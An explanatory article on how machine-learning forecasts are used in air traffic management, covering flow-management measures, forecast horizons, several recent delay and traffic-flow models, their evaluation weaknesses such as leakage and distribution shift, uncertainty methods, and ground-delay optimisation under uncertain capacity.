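# Machine-learning forecasts and real-time data in air traffic management: reliability, failure and human oversight

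## How air traffic is managed and where forecasts are used

Air traffic management moves aircraft between airports while keeping them a safe distance apart and not sending more of them to one place than the people there can handle. Air traffic controllers instruct aircraft, mostly by radio, to maintain a minimum distance called separation. At cruising height, this is typically 5 nautical miles (about 9 km) horizontally or 1,000 feet (about 300 m) vertically (Quintana, 2025, *Development of a Conflict Detection System for Air Traffic Control*). Traffic managers never instruct aircraft. They handle flow management, which means delaying, rerouting or spacing out flights to keep demand within capacity, the number of flights that an airport or sector can safely handle in a given period. A sector is a block of airspace managed by one controller or a small team.

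Traffic managers use forecasts to judge how many flights will reach a sector in the afternoon and whether fog will close a runway, and controllers use them to judge whether two aircraft now 80 miles apart will meet. Machine learning, software that infers patterns from past data instead of following rules that engineers wrote, now produces a growing share of these forecasts. Errors in planning forecasts mostly cause delays and waste fuel, but an error in predicting two aircraft's paths can lead to deaths. Planning errors can also affect safety because planning determines how much traffic each controller has to handle.

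### One flight, from schedule to landing

For a hypothetical flight from Denver to San Francisco, the airline picks a departure time months ahead, and so does every other airline that wants to land at about the same hour. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which runs air traffic control in the United States, is bringing in planning software called SMART for this early stage. According to the FAA's *MODERN SKIES* (2026), SMART should let the agency deal with expected delays days, weeks or months in advance.

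On the day itself, forecasters expect low cloud at San Francisco. Under the FAA's *Section 2. Organizational Responsibilities*, local traffic managers agree with the tower and the approach control unit on an arrival rate, the number of landings the airport can take per hour. If demand looks likely to exceed that rate for a long time, the Command Center, the FAA's national flow-management office, can start a ground delay programme, which holds flights at their departure airports. Low cloud and poor visibility are the most common cause of the reduced arrival rates that lead to these programmes, according to the FAA's *Traffic Management Initiatives*.

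The Command Center gives each flight an arrival slot and works backwards from it. Suppose the Denver flight meant to take off at 15:30 and needs 2 hours 20 minutes in the air, so that it would land at 17:50 on the same clock. If its slot is 18:40, its new take-off time is 16:20, and the passengers wait 50 minutes at Denver. The flight will meet its slot only if it takes off at the assigned time and the estimate of flying time is right, which is why the FAA's *ENR 1.9 Air Traffic Flow Management and Airspace Management* tells pilots to depart as close as possible to the assigned time.

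Controllers direct the flight from the runway onwards. A tower controller clears it for take-off, and sector controllers in regional centres then pass it from one to the next. Traffic managers can still change its path, but only through those controllers. If storms close the planned route, a traffic manager can define a new one and send it electronically to the sector controller, who issues it to the pilots. Closer to San Francisco, planning software may assign times for crossing particular points, and controllers use speed changes and turns to meet them. An approach controller then puts the flight in line, and a tower controller clears it to land.

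European practice differs mainly in who decides. Each control centre has a flow management position, a desk that represents local capacity, while EUROCONTROL, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a Network Manager that monitors the whole continent. *ATFCM Operations Manual* (Pierre, 2025) divides their planning into a strategic phase that ends seven days before the flight, a pre-tactical phase over the next six days, and a tactical phase on the day. The local desk and the Network Manager try to agree on each measure with airlines and airports. If they can't, the local desk decides on restrictions within its own area, and the Network Manager remains responsible for measures that affect several areas.

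### The main flow measures

A ground delay programme makes aircraft wait on the ground instead of in the air, so they burn little fuel and take up no controller's attention while they wait. An airspace flow programme does the same for flights through a congested block of airspace, rather than flights to an airport. A ground stop is a blunter measure that keeps every flight meeting some criterion, such as all departures to one airport, on the ground until the office that ordered the stop agrees to release them. It is normally ordered with little or no warning.

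Other measures act on flights in the air as well. A reroute sends traffic around storms, military areas or crowded sectors. Spacing in trail, which Americans call miles-in-trail, sets a minimum gap between successive aircraft on the same path. At 480 knots an aircraft covers 8 nautical miles a minute, so a gap of 20 miles lets one aircraft through every two and a half minutes, or 24 an hour. Traffic managers can also plan for aircraft to circle in holding patterns. The FAA's *Chapter 18. Traffic Management National, Center, and Terminal* explains that when the weather is expected to improve soon, aircraft already overhead can use the runway as soon as it has room.

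American rules require traffic managers to use the least restrictive method that works, and more restrictive methods need higher levels of approval. Neighbouring facilities can agree on a gap of 10 miles or less between aircraft. Larger gaps generally need the Command Center's approval, and a request for 40 miles or more requires a conference with it. Pierre describes a similar preference in Europe. Planners first try to add capacity, for instance by splitting a busy sector between two teams. They then look for room elsewhere by changing routes or heights, and restrict demand when those options fall short.

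In Europe, a restriction called a regulation caps the rate at which flights may enter a sector or reach an airport. The Network Manager's computers give each affected flight a departure slot, called a calculated take-off time. LVNL (2024), the Dutch air traffic control organisation, states that this time is issued no earlier than two hours before the flight expects to leave its stand, and that the flight may take off from 5 minutes before it to 10 minutes after it. Two flights with the same slot can therefore take off 15 minutes apart within the rules, so some bunching would remain even with a perfect forecast.

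### The data behind the forecasts

Airline schedules show planned flights months ahead. Flight plans, which airlines file much closer to departure, add the route, height and speed. After take-off, radar measures aircraft positions. Many aircraft also calculate their own position from navigation satellites and broadcast it, which helps where radar is sparse. Weather forecasts matter for both traffic demand and sector capacity, since a line of storms pushes flights into neighbouring sectors and lowers the number those sectors can take.

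Capacity data are the least automated. European flow desks must tell the Network Manager which sectors are open, which runways are in use, how long taxiing takes and how much traffic each sector can accept. Capacity also depends on staffing, because a centre cannot open a sector without controllers to work it. In the United States, facilities report runway closures, radar failures and computer outages to the Command Center by telephone or hotline. A forecast with excellent data on every aircraft in flight can therefore still be wrong because nobody has yet reported a radar failure. Combining the data has also been partly manual. When the FAA announced SMART in June 2026, it described staff using numerous screens and spreadsheets to find weather and airport capacity data held in different systems.

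### Forecast horizons, from months to seconds

The forecast horizon is how far ahead a forecast predicts. At the longest horizon, from months to about a week ahead, schedule planners compare the flights airlines want to operate with what airports and airspace can usually accept. They also account for known disturbances such as military exercises and major sports events. Most flight plans don't exist yet, so these forecasts rely on airlines' intentions and past traffic.

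Demand and delay forecasts cover the last few days and hours before flights operate. The Network Manager's PREDICT system forecasts traffic up to six days ahead by adding expected demand to historical traffic. On the day, a second system uses flight plans and live data to compare traffic with capacity. American traffic managers have a sector-load alert for the final hours. *A New Approach to Monitoring and Alerting Congestion in Airspace Sectors* (Gilbo, Smith and McKinney, 2014) describes the basic test, in which the software raises an alert for any 15-minute interval when predicted demand exceeds a threshold called the Monitor Alert Parameter. The FAA's *Section 9. Monitor Alert Parameter* recommends looking 1.5 to 2.5 hours ahead and allows traffic managers to lower the threshold for storms, turbulence or failed equipment.

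Forecasts that look less than about half an hour ahead predict which pairs of aircraft may conflict, rather than how many aircraft there will be. Medium-term conflict detection projects each trajectory (a flight's path in position, height and time) from its flight plan and the instructions that controllers have entered, and flags pairs that may lose separation. It looks up to 20 to 30 minutes ahead, according to *Tactical Controller Tool (TCT)*, an entry in the aviation safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary. The TCT itself looks about five to eight minutes ahead, usually works from current tracks, and lets a controller check whether an instruction just given will solve the problem.

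Short-term conflict alert comes next, with a forecast of two minutes or less. It typically takes each aircraft's measured position and height, assumes that the aircraft will hold its present course, and sounds a warning if two aircraft are about to come too close. EUROCONTROL (2017), in its guidelines on the alert, classes it as a safety net rather than a decision-support tool. Decision-support tools may let a controller handle more traffic, but a safety net exists only to catch mistakes, and planners are to ignore it when they calculate a sector's capacity. If the alert fails, the controller loses a protection but still has a manageable number of aircraft, whereas the failure of a tool that justified extra traffic leaves the controller to handle that traffic without it.

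The last prediction is made on board the aircraft by the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which works without ground equipment. It interrogates the transponders of nearby aircraft, which are radio devices that reply with data such as height. TCAS estimates the time until two aircraft are closest by dividing the distance between them by their closing speed. Six nautical miles at a closing speed of 900 knots gives 24 seconds. FAA briefing slides put the first warning, which helps pilots look for the other aircraft, at 20 to 48 seconds before the closest point. They put the second, an instruction to climb, descend or otherwise adjust the vertical path, at 15 to 35 seconds.

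Forecasts generally improve later in this sequence because they rely on measurements instead of plans, but fewer choices remain. A planner with three days can rearrange staff and routes, while a pilot with 20 seconds can only climb or descend. NASA's *About Air Traffic Management and Safety Project* states the aim of shifting traffic management "from tactical to strategic", which would mean making more decisions early, when there are the most options and the least certainty.

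### From a planning error to an overloaded controller

When a forecast gives a probability instead of a yes or no, its calibration matters, meaning how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. In *Uncertainty-Aware Conflict Detection Algorithm and Conflict Area Visualization for Air Traffic Controllers*, Nöhren, Ohneiser and Joy describe a conflict detector they built that simulates the same encounter many times with varying wind, speed and pilot reaction. It takes the share of runs that end in a conflict as the probability, and colours the pair of aircraft red above 90%. If the detector is well calibrated, about 95 of every 100 pairs that it rates at 95% would lose separation if left alone. This is hard to check in service because a controller who sees red will turn one of the aircraft to prevent a conflict.

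Machine-learning forecasts are also vulnerable to distribution shift, a difference between the conditions a model was trained on and those in which it is used. A model trained on data from ordinary summers may forecast poorly in a week when a closed border diverts traffic onto routes that rarely appear in that data.

When planning errors reach a controller, either demand is higher than forecast or capacity is lower than planners assumed. The safety article *ATFM Regulations* attributes excess demand to flights from outside the European area, which the restrictions do not cover, and to bunches of traffic that appear when another unit cancels a restriction. On capacity, Afshar (2016) reported criticism that the American sector thresholds were too simple, which implied that some did not mark the real limit. By early 2019 the FAA had replaced a method based on average flight time through the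 sector with one based on controller workload, according to its *Method for Calculating Monitor Alert Parameters*.

If a sector that can handle 15 aircraft at once gets 20, radio calls and handovers rise by roughly a third. The number of pairs that might conflict grows faster, from 105 to 190. Most of those pairs are far apart, so workload won't rise by that much, but it probably rises faster than the aircraft count. Quintana notes that excessive workload can lead to delayed responses or errors. A planning error then becomes a safety matter, so Pierre describes flow management as a protection against overload as well as a way of using airspace efficiently.

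Several defences remain. The sector-load alert may reveal the error an hour or two ahead, in time for a supervisor to split the sector if enough staff are available. Traffic managers can still impose spacing, reroutes or a ground stop, though a ground stop doesn't affect aircraft already in the air. The controller can ask the neighbouring sector to hold traffic back, which shifts some of the load to that sector. After that, safety depends on the controller's scanning and the conflict tools.

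Those tools help only as long as people keep checking them. Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation without enough checking. Complacency is reduced monitoring of a system because it usually works. Controllers have good reason to rely on the software when they are busy, which is also when an unnoticed miss does the most harm. SKYbrary warns against over-reliance because tactical tools that use only surveillance data are unreliable for climbing or descending aircraft, whose ground speed may change by more than 100 knots. Experiments have measured how controllers cope when conflict predictions are sometimes wrong.

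If the controller and the ground alert both miss a conflict, the remaining safeguards are TCAS and what the pilots can see. Safety studies cited in the FAA's TCAS booklet put near mid-air collisions with the system at less than a tenth of the number expected without it. They also found that TCAS would cause a few that would not otherwise have happened. It gives no protection against an aircraft without a working transponder, and it depends on accurate altitude reports and on pilots responding as its designers assumed.

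## How machine learning forecasts delays and traffic, and when the forecasts fail

To build a delay forecast, researchers collect records of past flights and adjust the numbers inside a model until its outputs come close to the actual delays. They then test the model on flights not used in training. Four models published in 2025 and 2026 use this method with quite different inputs. All four studies compare forecasts with outcomes, but none measures whether the forecasts helped traffic managers make better decisions.

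### Delay as a backlog of work

An airliner usually flies several legs a day, so a late arrival in the morning can still cause a late departure in the evening. Aghanya, Vu and colleagues (2025), in *Queue Up for Takeoff*, treat each aircraft as a queue with a single server, like a shop with one till. If the work takes longer than the schedule allows, the backlog delays later legs. Their model uses three consecutive legs by one aircraft and assigns the third leg's arrival delay to one of five classes, from 15 minutes or less to more than four hours.

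The inputs for each leg include the airline, airports, distance, scheduled times, actual departure time and departure delay. The model uses distance and time in the air to estimate a waiting time with the queueing formula W = S × ρ / (1 − ρ), where S is the average time a job takes and ρ is the share of time the server is busy. The average wait rises from S at ρ = 0.5 to 9S at ρ = 0.9. Three convolutional layers then find patterns in the inputs by sliding small filters along the sequence of legs. An attention step gives those patterns more weight where the estimated backlog is large. Finally, a recurrent network goes through the legs in order, carrying memory from each to the next, and outputs the delay class.

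The team used flights from four months of 2022, with about 198,000 American three-leg chains for training and 42,000 for testing. The best version classified 92.7% of the test chains correctly, against 91.4% for the strongest earlier network in the comparison. The researchers then applied models trained on American flights to European ones, which meant dropping a weather-delay field that European records lack. The version that performed best in this test scored 91.3% in the United States and 83.5% in Europe, so its error rate nearly doubled. A voting combination of standard classifiers scored 81.1% on the same European flights.

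The forecast horizon is shorter than it appears because the third leg's own departure delay is one of the inputs. The forecast can therefore be made only after that flight has left, when much of its arrival delay is already visible. A flight that leaves 90 minutes late will usually land roughly 90 minutes late. The published comparisons don't include a rule that simply copies the departure delay, which would have been an informative baseline.

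### Delay that the turnaround absorbs

An aircraft that lands 40 minutes late and leaves 10 minutes late has absorbed 30 minutes of delay on the ground. Airlines build slack into schedules for this purpose. Zhou (2025), in *Integrating Delay-Absorption Capability into Flight Departure Delay Prediction*, accounts for this recovery by forecasting departure delays in two stages. The first stage estimates the probability that a flight will recover at least as much delay as its airline usually recovers at that airport. The second uses this probability, along with the schedule, weather and congestion, to estimate the chance that the flight will leave more than 15 minutes late. Both stages use boosted decision trees, which add up the predictions of many small trees, each fitted to the errors of the earlier ones.

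The data cover US domestic flights from June to August 2023, about 500,000 a month, with hourly weather for 342 airports. The forecast uses the inbound aircraft's delay as an input, so it becomes available at about the time that aircraft lands.

Zhou scores the model mainly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen late flight receives a higher score than a randomly chosen punctual one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, while a single-stage model reached 0.865 and the two-stage model 0.898. The more useful finding for a traffic manager may be how much delay absorption varies with the weather. On 6 August 2023, in heavy rain and mist, departures from Atlanta left 61.6 minutes late on average, and late-arriving aircraft typically lost another 5 to 25 minutes on the ground. On 22 August, a clear day, late arrivals recovered 2 to 25 minutes.

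### A language model joined to trajectories

Phisannupawong, Damanik and Choi (2025), in *LLM4Delay*, forecast how long a flight will take from entering the terminal area around Incheon Airport in South Korea until it arrives. The entry time and the scheduled arrival time are known, so this duration is the only unknown part of the delay.

Much of the relevant information is text: flight details, the latest weather report, the airport forecast, and notices about closed runways or broken equipment. The system passes this text to a language model, a network trained on large amounts of writing to predict the next word. A separate network, trained beforehand on Incheon traffic, compresses each aircraft trajectory into 320 numbers. These trajectories include those of the flight in question, the other aircraft in the area and some that have recently finished. A small adapter converts each set of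 numbers into the form the language model uses for a fragment of a word. The language model then processes the text and trajectories as one sequence, and a small output network turns the result into minutes. Training changes only the adapter and the output network.

The team built a dataset for each month of 2022 and tested on the latest 10% of each. Their system's mean absolute error, the average size of the error regardless of direction, was 1.13 minutes. Boosted trees without trajectories had an error of 2.80 minutes, and the best model with the flight's own trajectory had an error of 1.40. Removing all trajectories from the system raised its error to 3.33 minutes, while removing all the text raised it only to 1.17, an increase of under three seconds. The system's accuracy therefore comes mostly from trajectories, although an average is a poor measure of the value of a runway-closure notice,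 which matters a great deal but only on a few days.

The test also sampled two moments from each flight, anywhere between entry and arrival. Some forecasts therefore came when the aircraft had nearly arrived, which presumably makes the average look better.

### Traffic flow from the state of each aircraft

*Unlocking air traffic flow prediction through microscopic aircraft-state modeling* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents AeroSense, a model that forecasts traffic flow from the aircraft in the air at the time of the forecast. Most other forecasts extend a series of past counts. AeroSense predicts how many different aircraft will appear in the next 15 minutes in each of two zones around one airport, a low approach zone and a busier one above it.

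AeroSense describes each aircraft with 18 numbers. These cover its position, speed and heading, the speed and height the pilots have set on the control panel, its relation to the zone boundaries, and the time of day. A small network processes each aircraft separately, and an attention step relates every aircraft to every other. The model then adds up the results, and two output networks produce the counts. Averaging the results instead would make five aircraft look much like 50 similar ones, and when the researchers tried it, the error in the upper zone rose from 1.45 aircraft to 3.90.

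The data run from March to October 2025, with the latest tenth held back for testing. The model's mean absolute error was 1.31 aircraft in the approach zone, where a typical count is about 12, and 1.45 in the upper zone, where it is about 34. Repeating the previous count gave errors of 2.45 and 4.23, and the best model based on past counts gave 1.52 and 2.68. A much simpler network that also started from individual aircraft had errors of 1.52 and 1.69, so most of the gain in the upper zone seems to come from the choice of inputs rather than the attention step.

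AeroSense now runs at the airport as an extra monitor, and staff make all the decisions. On 4 June 2026 it produced a forecast every minute without retraining on 2026 data, and its average errors were 1.20 and 1.46 aircraft.

### Why a good average can hide a bad day

In Zhou's data, 22.8% of flights left more than 15 minutes late, so a rule that called every flight punctual would be right 77% of the time but would never identify a late flight. Recall and precision are more informative than accuracy. Recall is the share of late flights that the model flags, and precision is the share of flagged flights that are late.

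The two-stage model had a precision of 82% and a recall of 67% at the cut-off chosen to balance them. Out of 1,000 flights, about 228 would be late. The model would flag 186 flights, of which 153 would be late and 33 would not, and it would miss the other 75 late flights. Those 108 errors give an accuracy of 89.2%. (The paper's abstract gives 89.2% as the precision, but its results contradict this.) Lowering the cut-off to 0.5 raises recall to 73% and reduces precision to 72%.

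In these figures, a delay of 16 minutes counts the same as one of five hours. Aghanya and colleagues use five classes that separate such delays, but their summary scores weight each class by its size. Recall averaged this way always equals accuracy, which is why both are 0.927, so it adds no information about long delays. If 1% of flights were delayed by more than four hours, a model could miss all of them and lose only one percentage point of accuracy.

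A model can have fairly high accuracy even when it barely distinguishes delayed flights from punctual ones. In *Aeolus*, Xu, Yuan and colleagues (2025) assembled a dataset of almost 55 million American flights and tested standard models on part of it. One model reached 77% accuracy on arrivals with an AUC of 0.56, where 0.5 is chance.

Mean absolute error has a similar weakness, because many small misses can outweigh a few large ones. In the Incheon results, for example, the average miss was smaller in July than in January, at 1.18 minutes against 1.31. But the mean squared error, which counts one ten-minute miss as heavily as a hundred one-minute misses, was larger in July, at 4.63 against 3.17, so July must have had some much worse misses. Korea's rainy season, which includes July, may be the reason, but the published scores are broken down by month, not by weather.

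Storm days are rare, so poor forecasts on those days barely lower a model's average accuracy for the season. Suppose a model classifies 90% of flights correctly on 91 days of a summer and 50% on one stormy day, when managers most need the forecast. With equal traffic each day, its overall accuracy is 89.6%, less than half a percentage point below its accuracy on the other days.

AeroSense had the same trouble with busy periods on 4 June. Wang and colleagues set a warning threshold at the 90th percentile of the previous week's counts, which was 19 aircraft in the approach zone and 50 in the upper zone. Recall was 0.65 in the approach zone, so the model missed about a third of the busy periods there despite an average error of 1.2 aircraft. During a busy period, even a small undercount can put the forecast below the threshold. In the upper zone, recall was 0.79, but 29% of the warnings were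 false.

### A sector limit of 40 and a forecast of 36

Suppose a sector can take 40 flights an hour and the forecast for the next hour is 36. Whether that is comfortable depends on how far the forecast tends to miss. If errors follow a normal distribution centred on zero with standard deviation σ, the chance of exceeding the limit is

P(more than 40) = 1 − Φ((40 − 36) / σ),

where Φ is the share of a standard normal distribution below a given value. With σ = 4, the limit is one standard deviation above the forecast and the chance is about 16%, or one hour in six. With σ = 2, it is two standard deviations away and the chance is about 2%, or one hour in 44. (Flights come in whole numbers, so a more careful calculation gives 13% and 1%.) The screen shows 36 in both cases. A manager who sees only that number cannot tell which situation holds. What to do about a 16% chance is another matter,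 since holding flights has its own costs.

A published average error isn't enough to determine σ for a particular hour either. For normal errors, the mean absolute error is about 0.8σ. If σ is 2 on 95 days out of 100 and 8 on the five stormy ones, the overall mean absolute error is about 1.8 flights. From that average, the manager would infer a σ of 2.3 and a 4% chance of exceeding the limit, but on a stormy day the true chance is 31%. The storm may also lower the sector's limit, so the manager could be comparing an unreliable forecast with an out-of-date capacity.

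The spread also varies for more ordinary reasons, such as the phase of flight. *Computational Methods for Probabilistic Inference of Sector Congestion in Air Traffic Management* (2013) compared trajectory predictions with recorded flights and found that errors differed by 5 to 6 minutes between climbing and cruising. It also cites a 9-minute difference between proposed and active flights. The forecast for a given hour should therefore have a larger σ when most of the aircraft are still at their gates than when they are already cruising. A companion work, *Multiobjective Tactical Planning under Uncertainty for Air Traffic Flow and Capacity Management* (2013), uses this uncertainty about individual flights to calculate the probability that the sector becomes congested. The Incheon model and AeroSense each output a single number, although this idea is more than a decade old.

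### Leakage of later information

A forecast can use only information available when it is made. Historical datasets record later facts alongside earlier ones, so the later facts can end up in a model's inputs. Researchers call this leakage. Xu and colleagues point to two common causes. One is using weather data from after the forecast time. The other is splitting flights at random into training and test data, which puts flights from the same stormy afternoon in both. A model can then score well by matching a test flight to training flights from that afternoon, which it could not do for tomorrow's flights.

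Both models built on airline records may rely on information that is unavailable when a forecast is made. The American weather-delay field records the minutes that an airline attributes to weather afterwards, so no forecaster would have it. In tests by Aghanya and colleagues, removing the field lowered one version's accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and raised another's by almost six. The backlog estimate also uses time in the air, which is unknown for the third leg until the aircraft lands.

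Zhou's model uses turnaround time as an input, but the paper does not make clear whether this is the actual or the scheduled time on the ground. If it is the actual time, it largely reveals the delay the model is meant to predict. The rule for linking flights also accepts an inbound flight only if it landed before the aircraft's next scheduled departure. This excludes aircraft that landed later, even though they are the surest source of late departures.

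The Incheon and AeroSense teams split their main datasets by date, and the Incheon team also used only weather reports and notices available at the time of each forecast. Strict splits tend to produce lower scores. Xu and colleagues ran a date-ordered benchmark on two weeks of June 2024, and six standard models had AUCs between 0.56 and 0.62 on arrivals, far below Zhou's 0.898. Leakage can't explain all of that gap, because the studies cover different periods and targets, and the inbound aircraft's delay is itself a strong predictor.

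### Distribution shift, rare weather and poor calibration

Moving the queue-based model to Europe is the clearest measured case of distribution shift among the four. The Incheon system would need even more work at a new airport because it would first need a new trajectory network trained on local traffic.

Conditions at a single airport also change over time. *Analyzing Flight Delay Prediction Under Concept Drift* (Giusti, Carvalho and colleagues, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of change. In the first, the mix of flights changes. An airport may add evening flights, for example, but if they follow the same delay pattern as before, a model can often still predict them well. In the second, the relationship between inputs and delays changes. If a new runway halves evening delays, a model trained on older data will overestimate them. The paper's Brazilian data include the 2014 football World Cup,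 when most of the country's airports gained capacity and the mix of flights and passengers changed. New airline schedules cause similar but smaller changes.

The pandemic was a much larger break. Airlines cancelled most of their flights in the spring of 2020, so a model trained on 2019 data would have relied on links between time of day and congestion that no longer held. The recovery then changed conditions again. The Aeolus dataset covers 2016 to 2024, so researchers can train models on the years before the break and test them on the years after it.

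Wang and colleagues tested AeroSense less severely, holding out each month from June to October 2025 in turn and training on the other four. Its average error rose to 1.66 aircraft in the approach zone, slightly worse than the best model based on past counts, and to 1.73 in the upper zone, where it was still much more accurate than that model. The training data included some months after the test month, so a real forecaster would face a harder task.

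Rare weather is difficult for machine-learning models partly because they have few examples to learn from. A particular combination of wind, storm position and runway closure may occur once in several years of records. AeroSense has no weather input, so a storm affects its forecast only after aircraft have begun to turn or slow down. The paper lists weather as a possible addition. One day of live results can't show how AeroSense would perform in a severe storm.

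A model's predicted probabilities may not be calibrated. Zhou gives late flights extra weight during training because they are the minority. This helps the model find them but usually raises the probabilities, so a score of 0.6 need not mean a 60% chance of delay. AUC can't reveal this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores. Only comparing the probabilities with outcomes can, and that takes many observations when events are rare. If a limit has a 2% chance of being exceeded in each of 100 hours, it may well be exceeded in none, two or four of them.

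### When a correct forecast looks wrong

Traffic managers use forecasts of congestion to prevent it. Suppose the forecast is 46 flights for a sector that can take 40. Managers delay some departures, and 38 flights arrive. The forecast then appears to have been off by eight flights, although 46 might well have come if nobody had acted.

This record can harm later training more than it harms the model's score. If engineers retrain the model on it, the model learns that the conditions before the restriction lead to 38 flights. The next time those conditions occur, it forecasts 38, managers see no reason to act, and 46 arrive. A missed peak stays in the data unchanged because nobody intervened. The record therefore makes useful warnings look like false alarms, and a model that rarely warned could appear more accurate than one whose warnings managers acted on.

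Delay data have a similar fault. If a ground delay programme holds a flight for 50 minutes, the airline's record shows that it left 50 minutes late. A model trained on such records is partly a model of how traffic managers behaved, so its forecasts may drift when their habits or software change, even if weather and schedules stay the same.

One remedy is to log every restriction and give it to the model as an input, so that it forecasts, for example, 38 with the restriction and 46 without it. The second number is still hard to check, because managers rarely leave a predicted overload alone. Another remedy is to score the model only on hours without restrictions, but that excludes most of the busy hours. Analysts can also reconstruct the original demand from flight plans filed before the restriction and simulate the traffic. None of the four studies reports testing any of these remedies. The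 problem probably matters less for AeroSense's 15-minute forecasts than for forecasts several hours ahead, because the shorter forecasts give managers less time to change the outcome.

### Ways to state and monitor uncertainty

The simplest improvement on a single-number forecast is a prediction interval, such as "between 30 and 42 flights, with 90% confidence". Some models predict a whole probability distribution. Xu and colleagues score these distributions with the continuous ranked probability score, which compares each distribution with what happened and penalises it for being far from the actual outcome or needlessly wide.

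A useful prediction interval should widen when the situation becomes unclear. *Probabilistic Multi-Agent Aircraft Landing Time Prediction* (2025) describes a case in which one arriving aircraft left the usual pattern. The model then predicted much later landings for other arrivals and gave much wider intervals, particularly for aircraft farther out, because the landing order was no longer clear. However, one example is little evidence of whether the intervals are accurate over thousands of flights.

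Conformal prediction adds intervals to the forecasts of almost any model. An analyst sets aside, say, 1,000 past forecasts, sorts their errors by size and takes the 901st. If that error is seven flights, a forecast of 36 becomes a range of 29 to 43. The method guarantees that such ranges will contain at least 90% of outcomes on average, without assuming a normal distribution, provided the new cases resemble the old ones.

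That condition is the weak point in air traffic. The guarantee also applies only on average. If storms occur on 5% of days, a 90% range could cover 92% of outcomes on ordinary days but only 52% on stormy ones. *Air Traffic Controller Workload Level Prediction using Conformalized Dynamical Graph Learning* (2023) applied the method to workload ratings that participants gave during a traffic simulation, allowing a 5% error rate. For the participant whose results it shows, the ranges contained most of the ratings but missed several.

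Adaptive versions widen the range after misses and narrow it after a run of successes. *CONTINA* (2025) combines this with a model of the spread and reports narrower ranges that still contained the true value often enough on four datasets. The datasets cover demand for city transport such as taxis and shared bicycles, so the result is encouraging for aviation but is not evidence that the method works there. An adaptive method also has to miss before it can adjust, which is a problem when a storm lasts only a few hours.

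Software can also compare each new input with the training data and warn when the input is very different. None of the four designs includes such a check. AeroSense could benefit from one. When its developers deleted up to 30% of the aircraft from the input, its errors grew, most of all when the missing aircraft were inside the controlled zones, but the output would still have looked like an ordinary count. A check on inputs can't detect that familiar conditions have begun to produce different delays, so someone also has to keep comparing forecasts with outcomes.

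Giusti and colleagues tested what to do when those comparisons worsen. Using Brazilian flights from 2000 to 2018, they compared a model trained once, a model retrained every year, and a model retrained only when a statistical test detected a change. Retraining worked better than training only once, because their data changed often. Detection worked better with months or years of data than with shorter periods, because longer records include the normal seasonal cycle. But a detector that needs a year of data will be slow to detect a new schedule.

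How often a model needs retraining probably depends on the airport and the task. On 4 June 2026, seven months after its training data ended, AeroSense's average errors were about the same as in its 2025 tests. Monitoring only average error would not have revealed a problem that day, even though the model missed a third of the busy periods in the approach zone.

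## Deciding how many flights to hold on the ground when airport capacity is uncertain

Managers who start a ground delay programme have to decide whether to hold flights before they know what the weather will be. For a flight two hours from San Francisco, they rely on a forecast of how many aircraft the airport will be able to land when that flight arrives. If they hold the flight and the bad weather never comes, passengers wait for nothing and a landing slot goes unused. If they release it and the weather does come, the aircraft may have to circle or divert.

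### A worked example

In this example, 45 flights are due in one hour at an airport that can land 45 in clear weather and 30 in a storm. An hour's delay has an illustrative cost of 1 unit per flight on the ground and 2.5 units per flight in the air.

Holding 15 flights for an hour costs 15 units whether or not there is a storm. Releasing all 45 costs nothing if the weather is clear and 15 × 2.5 = 37.5 units in a storm, so the expected cost is 37.5p, where p is the probability of a storm. The two choices cost the same at p = 15 / 37.5 = 0.4, and holding costs less when p is higher.

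This threshold is the cost of ground delay divided by the cost of airborne delay. Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Integrated Prediction and Distributionally Robust Optimization for Air Traffic Management*, write that airborne delay typically costs 1.2 to 3 times as much as ground delay, which would put the threshold between 0.33 and 0.83.

With only two possible capacities, the plan with the lowest expected cost is to hold either all 15 flights or none. With more possible capacities, holding only some of them can be best. Suppose the airport has a 30% chance of landing 30 flights, a 30% chance of landing 36 and a 40% chance of landing 45. Nine of the 15 flights would exceed capacity in both of the lower cases, which together have a 60% chance, so managers should hold those nine. The other six would exceed capacity only in the worst case, so managers should release them. The expected cost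 is 9 + 0.3 × 6 × 2.5 = 13.5 units, compared with 15 for holding all 15 flights and 18 for holding none. A manager who planned for the most likely capacity, 45, would hold none.

### The cost of a miscalibrated forecast

Suppose a model puts the chance of a storm at 0.3 when it is really 0.5. Managers release all 45 flights and expect this to cost 11.25 units. The true expected cost is 18.75, compared with 15 for holding. If the storm comes, 15 aircraft circle near the airport, and controllers must keep them separated while landing the other 30.

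In the opposite error, the model gives a probability of 0.5 when the true probability is 0.3. Managers then hold 15 flights at a cost of 15 units, when releasing them would have cost 11.25 on average. The loss is again 3.75 units, but it consists of waiting passengers and empty landing slots.

Errors that don't cross the threshold don't change the decision. If a model gives a storm a probability of 0.45 when the true probability is 0.9, managers still hold the flights. Average accuracy is therefore a poor guide to a forecast's value for this decision, and so is AUC. A model that halved every true probability would have the same AUC as one that gave the true probabilities, but managers who trusted it would release all the flights whenever the true chance of a storm was below 0.8.

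### Planning for one forecast or for many

Stochastic optimisation treats the forecast probabilities as correct and finds the plan with the lowest expected cost, as in the worked example. Classical robust optimisation takes a chosen range of capacities, ignores how likely each one is, and plans for the worst. If that range included 30, managers using this method would hold 15 flights even when the chance of a storm was 1%.

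Distributionally robust optimisation falls between these. It assumes that the forecast probabilities are roughly right, considers every set of probabilities close to them, and picks the plan with the lowest expected cost under the worst of these. If the forecast is 0.3 and planners allow for an error of 0.15 either way, the worst probability is 0.45. Releasing every flight would then cost 16.9 units on average, so they hold 15 flights. Compared with releasing every flight, this adds an average of 3.75 units if the forecast was right and saves 3.75 if the true probability was 0.5.

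Wu, Estes and Li (2023), in *Distributionally Robust Airport Ground Holding Problem under Wasserstein Ambiguity Sets*, set this out formally for one airport. A plan x gives each flight an arrival time, and so a take-off time. Let a_t be the number of flights planned to arrive in period t, and K_t the number the airport can actually land. The number left waiting in the air at the end of the period is

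q_t = max(0, q_{t−1} + a_t − K_t).

Let G(x) be the cost of ground delay and A(x, K) the cost of airborne delay, which is the sum of all the q_t multiplied by the cost of one period in the air. With P as the forecast distribution of capacities, stochastic optimisation solves

minimise over x: G(x) + E_P[A(x, K)],

where E_P is the average under P. The distributionally robust version solves

minimise over x: G(x) + max { E_R[A(x, K)] : W(R, P) ≤ ε }.

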